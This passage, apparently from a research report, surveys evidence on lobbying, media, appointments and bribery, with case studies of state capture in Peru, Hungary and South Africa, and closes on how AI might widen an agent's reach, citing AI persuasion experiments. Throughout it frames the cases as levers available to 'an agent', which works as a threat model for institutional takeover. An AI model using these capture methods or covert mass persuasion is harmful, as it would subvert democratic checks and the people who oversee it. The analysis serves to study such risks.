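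Money can also influence legislators in ways that outcomes don't show. One lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues about an ally in Congress who voted with the lobbyist's side but wouldn't press other members to do the same. The lobbyist thought the ally was hoping to raise money from business, especially technology companies. The ally's vote would count as a success for the lobbyist's side, even if the prospect of donations had kept him from leading on the issue.

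### When the White House takes a side

The presidential administration had a much larger effect than money. Defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. Challengers had a 24% chance of getting some change if the administration supported them or stayed out, and a 6% chance if it opposed them. Members of Congress had no comparable effect.

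These estimates rest on only 30 issues, 12 on which the administration wanted change and 18 on which it defended existing policy. Presidents may also avoid fights they expect to lose, which would make them look more powerful than they are. Still, the AIDS drugs dispute shows how much one office can do. After Congress dropped the activists' provision from a trade bill, President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

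The White House offers an outside agent the most far-reaching influence, but also the most competition for it. If lobbying shaped the president's position, the analysis counts the lobbyists' influence as the president's.

### Voters, the affluent and organised groups

In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study that newspapers summarised as proof that the United States is an oligarchy. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support for the change among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, and counted the powerful interest groups for and against it. They then checked whether the change happened within four years.

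In a single statistical model of affluent citizens, interest groups and average citizens, the affluent had a weight of 0.76, interest groups 0.56 and average citizens 0.03. A proposal had a 16% chance of adoption when five powerful groups strongly opposed it and none supported it, and a 47% chance when groups were strongly in favour.

The comparison between average and affluent citizens is the weakest part of the analysis. The two groups' views are so similar that a statistical model can hardly separate their effects. Bashir (2015) tested this with artificial data in which average citizens had a true weight of about 0.4, and the estimated weight was still essentially zero in more than 20% of trials. In the real data, the two groups took opposite sides on 185 questions, and average citizens got their way on 47% of them. This doesn't prove that they had influence, because they were more likely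 than the affluent to oppose change, and most proposals fail anyway.

Gilens had earlier tried to separate the groups by looking only at proposals on which their support differed by more than ten points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this can also mislead. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of four kinds of proposal:

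| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share that become law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Across all these proposals, the poor appear powerless, because on average 35% become law whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor support them. But when the proposals are divided into those the affluent like more and those the poor like more, the ones with more support from the poor pass more often in both groups. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, a pattern that appears within each part of the data but vanishes or reverses when the parts are combined.

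Two explanations fit the table equally well. Officials may respond only to the affluent, or they may respond to everyone equally while the proposals that the affluent prefer get an extra ten points from another source, such as the backing of business groups. Enns found that the real data can't distinguish between them either. When he simulated officials who ignored the poor, a corrected version of the method still showed officials responding to the poor.

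The affluent in these data, at the 90th percentile of income, aren't rich donors. Their family income in 2022 was about $155,000, which Enns compares to that of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”*, accepts the statistical point but finds it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a lot between the 90th and the 100th percentile. He may well be right, but surveys of this kind include too few billionaires to show it.

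The finding about interest groups holds up better, because their positions are only weakly related to public opinion. When Enns treated the public as one group, public opinion and interest groups predicted policy about equally well. Business groups had about twice the weight of mass-membership groups, but Bashir points out that much of this advantage comes from their greater number. Gilens and Page had found the two kinds of group about equally influential after adjusting for that difference in number.

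These results seem to conflict with those from the 98 issues, where having more groups from *Fortune* magazine's list of the most powerful lobbies didn't help a side win. The reason may be that Gilens and Page subtracted the groups against a proposal from those in favour, while Baumgartner and colleagues counted only a side's own allies. Groups on the list opposed each other on 17 of the 98 issues, and an agent that recruits a powerful group gains less if its rival recruits one too. This difference in counting is a likelier explanation than the one in Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014), which suggests that a few entrenched groups matter while total spending cancels out. Gilens and Page used the same list with some industries added, so that doesn't explain why the listed groups made a large difference in one study and none in the other.

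### What clients pay for access

Lobbyists' incomes show what clients think access is worth. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24% on average and did not recover. An early version of the paper estimated the loss at about $177,000 a year per lobbyist, according to Mother Jones' *Senate Gold Mine* (2010).

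Lobbyists' revenue had not been falling similarly before the senators they were connected to left office, which makes it less likely that clients were leaving because a senator's career was already in decline. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes a finding by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues that revenue also dropped sharply after a small set of unexpected departures. They found larger drops for lobbyists connected to senators with more powerful committee seats, as one would expect if clients were paying to reach powerful people.

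The study measures what clients paid, which may differ from what they got. On the 98 issues, the side with more former officials among its lobbyists won only 55% of the time. Clients might be overpaying, or both sides might be buying access that cancels out. Clients might also be buying information. A former aide who knows what the senator is likely to accept can tell a client what to ask for, and that helps an agent steer even if it doesn't change the senator's mind.

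The lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue after the senator left office, so clients were also paying for expertise, other contacts or both. The other quarter depended on the senator staying in office. An agent that relies on a single former aide can lose its access in one election, and would have to hire people with ties to several offices to protect itself.

### Newspapers and television

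Researchers look for places where a channel or newspaper arrived for reasons unrelated to local politics, because outlets and audiences usually choose each other. Fox News started in 1996 and spread unevenly as cable companies added it. The political scientists Joshua Clinton and Ted Enamorado found that members of Congress whose districts got the channel became less supportive of President Clinton than similar members elsewhere, though the change took a few years. Cable companies didn't choose districts at random, so other differences between the districts could explain part of the result.

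Even if Fox News caused the whole change, a channel is an imprecise tool for an agent because it sends every district the same signal. An effect that takes years also can't change a vote next month.

The amount of coverage matters too, whatever its slant. To measure its effect, James Snyder and David Strömberg used the fact that newspaper markets and congressional districts often have different boundaries. A newspaper writes less about a representative when few of its readers live in the district, and how closely markets and districts overlap is largely a historical accident. They found that representatives with less coverage testified at fewer committee hearings and voted against their party less often, and that their districts received less federal money. An agent that works through party leaders probably has more influence over members who get little local coverage.

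Most lobbyists can't get any media coverage. A lobbyist for optometrists, who wanted Congress to pay for the training of new graduates, answered "No PR" when Baumgartner and colleagues asked about using the media. Reporters who do pay attention are trained to resist spin and report the other side. Across the 98 issues, the researchers found little sign that advertising, public relations or clever sound bites did much to change policy.

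### Judges, clerks and ready-made bills

One adviser can reach a large part of an institution by teaching its members. In the 1970s the law professor Henry Manne started an intensive two-week economics course for US federal judges, and almost half of them eventually attended. Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu compared judges' decisions before and after the course and found that afterwards the judges used more economic language, decided economic cases more conservatively, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave longer prison sentences.

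The judges chose to attend, so some may already have been moving in that direction. Comparing each judge with their own earlier record accounts for lasting differences between judges, but not for a change of mind that led a judge to sign up. The course also gave every judge the same message, so its organisers could make judges more sceptical of regulation in general but couldn't tell a particular judge how to rule in a particular case. Their influence could still last as long as the judge stayed on the bench.

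Law clerks are closer to individual decisions, since they research cases and draft opinions for a judge, usually for a year. Adam Bonica and colleagues estimated the politics of US Supreme Court clerks from their campaign donations, and found that more conservative clerks made a justice modestly more likely to vote conservatively. Justices pick their own clerks, so a justice who is becoming more conservative may hire people who agree. The researchers reduced this problem by using the timing of hiring, since justices choose clerks well before the cases those clerks will work on.

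An adviser can also write a text for others to adopt. In 2019, *USA Today* and its partners compared state bills with model bills written by industry and advocacy groups. They found more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models over eight years, of which more than 2,100 became law. A group with one good draft can therefore reach many legislatures with little extra work, although about four out of five copies failed. The copied wording shows where a bill came from but doesn't explain why it passed, since a legislator who already wanted the law may have borrowed the text to save time.

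Official experts may have as much influence as any of these advisers. Baumgartner and colleagues mention technical staff at the Congressional Budget Office and similar bodies, whose cost estimates can greatly affect the debate over a proposal. The study didn't measure this effect, because it counted only people who actively supported a side. An agent that could change the assumptions behind cost estimates would influence many bills without appearing on any side.

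### Agency rules

Researchers can compare public comments on proposed rules with the final rules. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee did this for almost 1,700 comments on about 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted.

Businesses may have been more persuasive because they sent better information about costs, or because agencies feared businesses would sue. Agencies may also have already been planning some of the changes. In any case, the food producers' association would have good reason to pay for its cost study, though the comments alone can't show how much a second study would add.

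Influence over one official can achieve more than a comment on a draft. In 1997 the chief lawyer of the US Interior Department issued an opinion that an 1872 law allowed mining companies only one ore-processing site per claim. The industry asked Congress to overrule him. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, the industry succeeded in the Senate but not in the House, and by the end of 1999 it had won only an exemption for one large mine. One legal opinion had changed policy, and the many veto players in Congress then protected the change. They didn't protect it from the department itself, where new appointees withdrew the restriction after the 2000 election.

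### Whether levers reach further when few people are watching

One might expect lobbyists to do best on technical questions that the public ignores, because fewer people will notice or object. Baumgartner and colleagues ranked the 98 issues by how much media and government attention each received, which allows a partial test of this idea.

| Attention | Issues | Policy had changed after four years |
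|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 31% |
| Moderate | 35 | 34% |
| High | 27 | 56% |
| Very high | 7 | 57% |

Change was more common on issues that got more attention, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The causation may also run the other way, since reporters write about bills that look likely to pass. Three of the four very prominent issues that ended in change were major presidential initiatives. The table counts changes but doesn't record who caused them, so it doesn't show whether lobbyists had more influence on obscure issues.

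In Congress, a lack of attention keeps an agent's opponents away, but it also keeps a bill off the calendar. Telecommunications companies spent years trying to repeal a 3% tax on phone service. They had the support of nearly 100 groups, including consumer organisations, and faced no organised opposition. The repeal still did not pass during the study period, partly because a weaker economy left Congress less interested in tax cuts outside the president's plans. Supporters of hearing tests for newborns waited about ten years before they got 22 grants to states, worth roughly $150,000 each.

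An agent that wants to keep a policy doesn't need space on a legislature's calendar, because a bill that nobody notices leaves the policy in place. Neither does an agent that can work through an official with the power to act alone, such as an agency lawyer, a trial judge or someone who writes cost estimates. The experiment with Wikipedia articles on Irish cases fits this pattern, since it found an effect only in the High Court, where judges have the least time to check.

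The clerks are an exception. Bonica and colleagues found larger effects in prominent, legally important and closely divided cases than in routine ones. They suggest that clerks persuade justices instead of deciding matters that justices leave to them. Justices may also have firmer views of the law in routine cases, where precedent often settles the answer.

Obscurity probably increases an agent's influence most in agencies and lower courts, where the 98 issues provide the least evidence. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that their sample may undercount disputes involving only an agency or a court, because the lawyers and engineers who handle them often don't register as lobbyists. They also say that a lobbyist with a secret project could have named a different issue when asked.

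## Cases of capture: Peru, Hungary and South Africa

Most of the lobbyists in the statistical studies worked legally, against rivals, and on one issue at a time. In Peru, Hungary and South Africa, small groups gained control over several institutions at once and kept it for months or years. Investigators later worked out many of their methods and, in Peru, how much was paid to control each institution.

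### What Montesinos paid in Peru

Alberto Fujimori, a political novice, won Peru's presidency in 1990. He made Vladimiro Montesinos, a lawyer and former army officer, his adviser and the effective head of the intelligence service. In 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution, but elections resumed in 1995. Montesinos then had to work through institutions that still looked democratic. He bribed their members and kept receipts, signed contracts and videotapes of the payments. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to reconstruct his spending from 1998 to 2000, when his main goal was a third term for Fujimori.

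Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more votes for a majority. Montesinos paid 17 of the 69 opposition members, 12 to join the party and five to remain in the opposition and act as informants. Most received between $5,000 and $20,000 a month. One negotiated for three weeks and got $50,000. A member's official pay was about $4,500 a month, plus about the same amount for expenses.

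The 17 don't include politicians on Fujimori's own side. McMillan and Zoido also list payments to six members of his party and three ministers, which brings the total to 26 politicians. Fujimori had entered politics without a party, and apparently Montesinos didn't trust members of the new one to vote as Fujimori wanted without being paid.

In the Supreme Court, three of five judges were enough to decide a case. In the lower courts, Montesinos had some power to choose which judge heard a case, so he could send sensitive cases to friendly judges. By 1997 the government had moved 73% of judges into provisional posts, from which it could dismiss them. But Montesinos paid many more than three judges. McMillan and Zoido name 38 judges and court officials, some of them known only from press reports. An agent that wants to win whatever case comes up needs friends in many courts.

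In television, Montesinos had to control every widely watched channel. He already controlled the state channel, and he bribed all five private broadcasters and a cable news service. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received $1.5 million a month. Channel 2 received $500,000 under a written contract that let him review each day's news before it aired and veto any journalist.

| Institution | Whom Montesinos needed | Cost per month |
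|---|---|---|
| Congress | 17 of 69 opposition members | Under $300,000 |
| Courts | Three of five Supreme Court judges, and friendly judges in lower courts | About $250,000 |
| Television | Every widely watched channel | Over $3 million |

The figure for judges is a rough estimate. McMillan and Zoido found about $100,000 in monthly payments, then added a guess for 26 judges whose bribes nobody had recorded. The figure for television is too low because it leaves out favours such as help with lawsuits and debts. The government also became Peru's largest advertiser and let media companies work off unpaid taxes by running free advertisements.

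### Why television cost ten times as much

Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month might not have tempted them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that this explains the whole difference, because the channels were deep in debt and their owners needed money.

They put more weight on hold-up power. Members of Congress had little of it because they were interchangeable. Montesinos had bought 12 party-switchers when ten were enough, so he could lose any two of them, and if one demanded more money he could approach somebody else. Groseclose and Snyder's vote-buying model also predicts a surplus of bought votes, but as a defence against a rival's bids, whereas in Peru the surplus protected Montesinos against further demands from the people he had already bribed.

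Any one of the television channels could expose Montesinos. Suppose the silence of six channels is worth $6 million a month to an agent, but is worth nothing if even one of them talks. Each owner can demand a large share of the $6 million, however many of the others the agent has paid, because one channel can destroy the whole amount by talking. A legislator, however, can't ask for much more than $20,000 if a colleague will sell the same vote for that price.

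Montesinos could also silence a channel by force, but this provoked a political backlash. In 1997 Channel 2 reported on torture by intelligence agents and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government stripped its majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his Peruvian citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to the minority shareholders. Crowds protested in Lima, the US House of Representatives condemned the move, and Fujimori withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after it heard the case. The other owners could see that the government would rather pay them than take over another channel.

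Television also mattered more because it lets citizens coordinate. A person who learns of a crime by the government gains little by protesting alone. Even if a million people know, each may stay at home because they can't tell whether the others know. A report on a popular channel informs viewers and lets them know that many others have heard it too. Montesinos cared much less about newspapers. He dismissed the respected daily *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, while Channel 4 reached two million people.

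McMillan and Zoido summarise the argument in a small model. V(M, J) is the value to Montesinos of what he controls. M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and J is the same for the judges. They leave out the politicians, who work like the judges in this account. Two checks are complementary if controlling both is worth more than the sum of controlling each alone:

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) + V(0, 1)

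They argue that controlling only the media had a positive value for Montesinos, V(1, 0), that controlling both the media and the judges had a larger one, V(1, 1), and that controlling only the judges, V(0, 1), was worth nothing, because without the media he would lose everything. For example, suppose the media alone are worth $2 million a month, the judges alone nothing, and both together $5 million. An agent that controls both and loses the judges is $3 million a month worse off. If it loses the media instead, it is $5 million a month worse off, even though it still controls the judges.

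The checks depended on each other, so each institution Montesinos captured made the next one safer to capture. A judge made the seizure of Channel 2 possible. When an opposition presidential candidate held a press conference, none of the bribed channels showed it. Honest judges who wanted to expose corrupt ones would have had trouble getting airtime, and the tabloids Montesinos paid could have smeared them.

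McMillan and Zoido conclude from the bribe prices that the news media were the strongest check on the government, though they limit this finding to Peru in the 1990s. The prices alone don't prove it, because the price of a bribe also depends on how many people can sell the same thing. Members of Congress were cheap to bribe partly because dozens of them could supply the same vote. If one person had controlled the whole opposition, Montesinos might have paid that person millions. The way the regime fell is better evidence that television was important.

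### How Montesinos kept control and lost it

Montesinos constantly checked that he was getting what he had paid for. He tapped the phones of allies as well as enemies, and 25 screens in his office showed live pictures from places such as Congress, the courts and the presidential palace. His staff transcribed the news around the clock, and he measured how much time each channel gave to each side. He met the television owners at 12:30 every day to plan the evening news, so if a channel strayed from its instructions, he could correct it the next day.

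Montesinos couldn't have enforced his contracts in court, so he paid monthly, which gave people a reason to keep cooperating. He paid at least one tabloid by the item, at $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline. The videotapes allowed him to ruin anyone who turned against him, including Fujimori, who therefore couldn't safely dismiss him.

This operation involved far more people than the votes required. The 17 opposition members, three judges and six private channels add up to 26 points of influence, but Montesinos dealt with more than 1,400 people. Some supplied money from other ministries or from arms deals, and some did favours for people he wanted to win over. An agent that counts only the decision-makers will badly underestimate how many people can expose it.

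On 14 September 2000, Fernando Olivera, an opposition congressman, held a press conference and played a tape of Montesinos paying Alberto Kouri, one of the 12 who had switched parties. Nobody knows how the tape got out of Montesinos's office. Channel N, a cable channel belonging to *El Comercio*, broadcast it again and again. The newspaper's owners valued their reputation and may have been impossible to bribe. Montesinos may also have thought the channel harmless, since it had only tens of thousands of viewers. He threatened the other channels, but they soon showed the tape too, perhaps because too many people had already heard about it. The government collapsed, and Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

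In the model's terms, Montesinos never fully controlled the media. Channel N and a few newspapers had criticised the government for years without bringing it down. They lacked proof, which Montesinos created by filming his bribes to keep the recipients loyal. The majority he had bought in April and May lasted less than six months.

The damage to the courts lasted longer. Alejandro Toledo, who became president in 2001, said in 2004 that he couldn't remove the corrupt judges because the law protected the independence of the courts. That protection should have stopped Fujimori from interfering with them.

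### How one majority was enough in Hungary

In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small ally won just over two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament with about 53% of the vote, so he didn't have to buy a majority. The parliament has only one chamber, and two-thirds of its members can replace the constitution without anyone else's consent. Fidesz wrote a new one the next year, enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and chose the new members itself. According to Infobae's *El Parlamento de Hungría elige 5 nuevos miembros independientes de la Corte* (2026), all 15 judges were eventually Orbán loyalists, elected for terms of nine or 12 years.

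Officials who objected could lose their posts. András Baka, the chief justice of the Supreme Court, criticised the government's judicial reforms, and in 2011 Fidesz removed him three years before his term ended. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2014 that this had violated his rights, according to ABC News' *Hungary’s Parliament taps András Baka as president as part of Orbán-era purge* (2026), but by then his successor had been in office for more than two years.

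Hungary still had a president, a constitutional court, a media regulator and a council that could veto the budget. In Tsebelis's terms, most of these veto players were absorbed, because Fidesz had filled them with people who rarely wanted to block its plans. An outside agent would have needed to influence only Orbán, as long as his members of parliament stayed loyal. After the 2022 election Fidesz held 135 of 199 seats, only two more than the 133 needed to change the constitution, so three rebels could have blocked an amendment.

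Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in 2015 and did not regain it until 2018, but Orbán kept control. The judges and regulators Fidesz had appointed stayed in office, and their terms could also outlast an election defeat, since a 12-year term covers three parliaments. Baka, in Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar*, says that Fidesz appointed such officials to keep its system alive after it lost power. Fidesz had also written many rules into laws that only a two-thirds majority could change.

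### Ownership and advertising in the Hungarian press

Fidesz and its allies came to control about 80% of the Hungarian media market, according to an independent analysis cited in KSAT's *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán’s defeat* (2026). Businesspeople close to the party bought independent outlets and changed or closed them. In 2016, for example, the largest political daily, *Népszabadság*, shut down suddenly after an investor with ties to Orbán acquired its parent company. Deutschlandfunk's *Ungarn ab jetzt ohne gedruckte Tageszeitung* (2026) reports that Orbán brought most of the press under government control through a single media foundation. Fidesz had nominated every member of the council that regulated the media, and the council allowed this concentration.

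The state then funded the outlets by buying advertising. It was the country's largest advertiser, and up to 90% of its advertising money went to pro-Fidesz media. 444 obtained part of the contracts for 2025, which show that the prime minister's cabinet office bought the space through two companies belonging to one businessman (*Az Origo fél év alatt félmilliárdot, a Pesti Srácok kétszázmilliót szakított állami*, 2026). The editor of a sports daily later said that when the government's people gave money first and then asked for something, it was proper to do it.

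Montesinos paid media owners who could still turn on him, so each could demand a large bribe. Orbán relied on owners whose businesses depended on his staying in power, so they had much less to gain by defecting. The advertising contracts were also legal on their face, so they didn't need the secrecy that made Montesinos vulnerable to one tape. Independent outlets such as 444 and Telex investigated the government for years without a comparable effect, perhaps because Fidesz had taken over most institutions openly, by passing laws, and no single story could do as much damage.

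### The 2026 election and what it reversed

Hungarians voted Orbán out on 12 April 2026, after 16 years in power. The winner, Péter Magyar, was a Fidesz insider until he broke with Orbán two years earlier, according to Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026). His party, Tisza, won about 53% of the vote to 38% for Fidesz. The electoral system gives the largest party a bonus, which had previously helped Fidesz, and Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, as n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026) reports. The research group Political Capital calculated that Tisza would have won two-thirds of the seats even without one of the rules that favour the winner, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026).

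The size of Magyar's majority mattered as much as winning. With 132 seats, he could have formed a government, but he would have faced a hostile president and constitutional court, a council able to veto his budget, and laws he couldn't amend, much the same position as Toledo's in Peru. His 141 seats allowed him to change the constitution, and on 13 July Tisza did so by 139 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted the vote.

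| Institution | Under Orbán | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Presidency | Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen | The amendment ended his term, and parliament elected Baka |
| Constitutional Court | 15 loyal judges | Judges must retire at 70, and parliament has elected six new ones |
| Budget | A fiscal council could veto it | The council has lost its veto, and the Constitutional Court can review budget laws |
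| Media regulator | Only Fidesz nominees | The governing party nominates half of the members and the opposition half |
| Public broadcaster | Promoted the government | New managers replaced much of the leadership, after a suspension of the news |
| State advertising | Up to 90% went to pro-Fidesz outlets | The money has stopped, and many of those outlets have shrunk or closed |

Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* gives the details of the amendment. Hungary's parliament also cut the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority, and it limited its members to 12 years in office and prime ministers to eight.

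The levers that depended on money failed fastest. By June one pro-Fidesz news site had dismissed its entire staff, and the daily *Magyar Nemzet* had dismissed half its employees and announced that it would become a weekly, according to Novinky.cz's *V Maďarsku kolabují média, která podporovala Orbánovu vládu* (2026). The outlets shared one source of income and collapsed together, though they had looked like separate levers. The court is changing much more slowly. Magyar Nemzet's *Öt új alkotmánybírót választott a tiszás többség* (2026) lists five judges who have left under the new rules and a sixth who must leave in November. Nine of the 15 will then still be Orbán-era appointees, and Infobae expects five of them to remain in 2028.

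Magyar removed President Sulyok by amending the constitution, the same method Orbán had used. Human Rights Watch said the changes recalled the Fidesz era, and Amnesty International argued that Sulyok had a right to a fair procedure. According to Večernji list's *Mađarski predsjednik potpisao zakon koji završava njegov mandat*, Sulyok signed the amendment but warned that it set a bad precedent. Baka defended the amendment before he became president, saying that a country under the rule of law couldn't use such measures, but that Hungary had become a captured state and they were justified if they led to a new constitutional order.

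Both sides may be right, because the changes to the media council and the term limits make another takeover harder, but a two-thirds majority can repeal them as easily as it passed them. An agent with enough influence over Magyar today would have nearly as much reach as one with influence over Orbán once had. Some habits have also survived the change of government. KSAT reports complaints that the new cabinet doesn't publish summaries of its meetings, and that officials left over from the Fidesz years still refuse or ignore some requests for information.

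### Appointments in South Africa

Jacob Zuma, South Africa's president from 2009 to 2018, could appoint and dismiss ministers and the heads of important agencies, though he had far less control over the constitution than Orbán. From 2018 to 2022, a commission led by the judge Raymond Zondo heard more than 300 witnesses on "state capture", the takeover of public bodies for private gain. Many of the allegations involved the Guptas, a business family close to Zuma. Zuma and the Guptas deny wrongdoing.

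The minister of public enterprises had a decisive say over the boards of state companies such as Transnet, which runs freight railways and ports, and the electricity company Eskom. The boards oversaw the chief executives, who oversaw purchasing. In 2010 Zuma dismissed the minister, Barbara Hogan, who had resisted his choice for the head of Transnet, and replaced her with Malusi Gigaba. Brian Molefe became Transnet's chief executive in 2011 and moved to Eskom in 2015. Gigaba and Molefe deny wrongdoing. Under this structure, an agent with influence over the president could influence contracts worth billions through a minister, a few board members and a chief executive, without winning over any railway staff.

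Zondo found that the method was more or less perfected at the South African Revenue Service (SARS), according to the Mail & Guardian. Zuma appointed an ally, Tom Moyane, to run the tax authority in 2014. Shapshak's *Zondo* reports the commission's finding that the two men had met the US consulting firm Bain & Company many months earlier to plan what they would do. *Zuma and Moyane played critical role in dismantling Sars* (DispatchLIVE, 2022) quotes Zondo's finding that the two men deliberately weakened the service by restructuring it, replacing key people and creating a culture of fear. Bain received contracts worth over 160 million rand on irregular terms, according to Corruption Watch's *Zondo calls for public appointment process for future Sars heads*.

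Moyane has always denied wrongdoing. Bain apologised for its part in the damage but, according to Moonstone's *How Zuma and Moyane exerted a ‘Bainful’ influence on Sars*, denies that it knowingly helped to harm the service or had any motive to do so.

Zondo wrote that the outcome was inevitable once Moyane arrived, which probably gives too much weight to one appointment. Moyane also needed the president's protection, a plan and time to push out the people in his way. Still, two officials and one firm of consultants are a very small group for an agency with thousands of employees. Their goal helps to explain why so few were enough. Zondo thought the service was a target because its investigators hindered organised crime. Moyane could stop investigations just by breaking up the units that did them, whereas he would have needed the investigators' cooperation to pursue innocent people.

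### Who resisted in South Africa

The National Treasury was much harder to take over than the tax service. In December 2015 Zuma replaced the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, with a little-known member of parliament. The currency and bank shares fell sharply, business and party leaders protested, and four days later Zuma appointed the experienced Pravin Gordhan instead. The deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, later said publicly that the Guptas had offered him Nene's job before Nene lost it, and that he had refused. Investors can sell government bonds without proving corruption or getting anyone's permission, which gave the Treasury a quick, independent source of warning that the tax service lacked.

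Thuli Madonsela investigated these claims as Public Protector, an ombudsman who can order remedies for state misconduct. In 2016 she ordered Zuma to set up a commission of inquiry and let the chief justice choose the judge to lead it, which kept Zuma from picking his own investigator. He challenged the order in court and lost in December 2017. The Constitutional Court had already ruled, in a case about public money spent on Zuma's home, that such orders are binding unless a court sets them aside.

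The Guptas also owned a media company, TNA Media, which published a newspaper called *The New Age* and held a series of breakfast briefings, according to TechCentral. But they controlled only a small part of the press. In 2017 the investigative group amaBhungane, *Daily Maverick* and News24 published stories based on a huge cache of emails leaked from the family's businesses. One *Daily Maverick* reporter spent four years investigating Moyane and the collapse of the tax service.

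The South African checks strengthened each other, as the captured ones in Peru had protected each other. Jonas's statement gave Madonsela something to investigate, the courts made her order binding, and journalists kept the subject in front of voters and the governing African National Congress. The party forced Zuma out in February 2018, after choosing a new leader. His successor dismissed Moyane the same year. Zuma later refused to answer to the commission, and the Constitutional Court sentenced him to 15 months in jail.

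### Comparing numbers, time and collapse

| | Peru | Hungary | South African tax service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | Bribes | A two-thirds majority and appointments | One appointment and a reorganisation |
| People or bodies needed | 17 opposition members, three judges on a case and six private channels | One party leader with at least 133 loyal members of parliament | A president and one commissioner, with a consulting firm |
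| How long it lasted | Under six months for the bought majority in Congress | 16 years | Four years |
| What broke it | A tape on an unbribed channel | An opponent's two-thirds majority | The president's fall, after pressure from courts, officials and the press |

The counts aren't strictly comparable, because each depends on where the person started. Orbán and Zuma began with powers that voters had given them, which an outsider would first have had to obtain. Montesinos began with a president on his side. None of the three men started with nothing and captured a state through a handful of people.

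The power to appoint gave much wider control than bribes did. Montesinos had to pay each member every month and watch each one for betrayal, and he bought only as many votes as he could afford. An appointee with a nine-year term needs no monthly payment and often shares the aims of whoever appointed them. An appointment is also public and usually legal, so a leak would reveal less. These advantages may explain why control lasted so much longer in Hungary than the bought majority did in Peru, although three countries are too few to rule out other causes, such as Orbán's popularity with voters.

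In each country, some person or institution outside the agent's control could still act. Montesinos hadn't bought Channel N, Orbán couldn't choose the voters, and Zuma didn't control the higher courts or, in the end, his own party. But an independent outlet didn't bring down Orbán, and a court ruling didn't save Baka's job. To be effective, a surviving check seems to need either strong evidence or another institution that will act on its findings.

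### The cases nobody knows about

These cases are on record partly because the control ended. If investigators get access to the files only after a government falls, a study of those files will leave out ongoing captures. It will therefore understate how long capture lasts and overstate the effect of whatever ended it. This is less of a problem for Hungary, because journalists and foreign courts described most of Orbán's methods while he was in power.

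Peru's bribe prices are known only because Montesinos filmed his crimes and asked for receipts. A more careful agent would have left much less evidence and might have needed a smaller network. The prices also come only from people who accepted bribes. Ivcher later told a reporter that, six months before he lost his citizenship, he had turned down $19 million for a government veto over his channel's news. If that is true, control of his channel, the one that resisted most, would have cost more than anything in the records.

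Failed attempts are even harder to find. Jonas spoke out, but an official who quietly refuses an offer seldom leaves a record, and neither does an agent that gives up early. The three cases can show that 17 legislators or one tax commissioner were enough in a particular country at a particular time, but without a count of the failures they can't be used to estimate how likely another agent with the same number of points of influence would be to succeed.

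## What AI changes in the number and reach of levers

Montesinos dealt with more than 1,400 people, many of whom could have exposed him, to keep control of a few dozen politicians, judges and broadcasters. AI might let an agent manage with fewer helpers. It could hold many conversations at once, reach many officials through an adviser they all use, or show the agent the effects of its actions sooner. Researchers have measured parts of each change, but no one has documented an AI system steering a legislature, court or agency.

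### AI against expert persuaders

An agent that wanted a separate conversation with each of a thousand people used to need a large staff. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems can persuade people in conversation as well as skilled humans can. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was a person or an AI system, and the researchers didn't say which. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

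The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most returned for a second round after practising against the AI system that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
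| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

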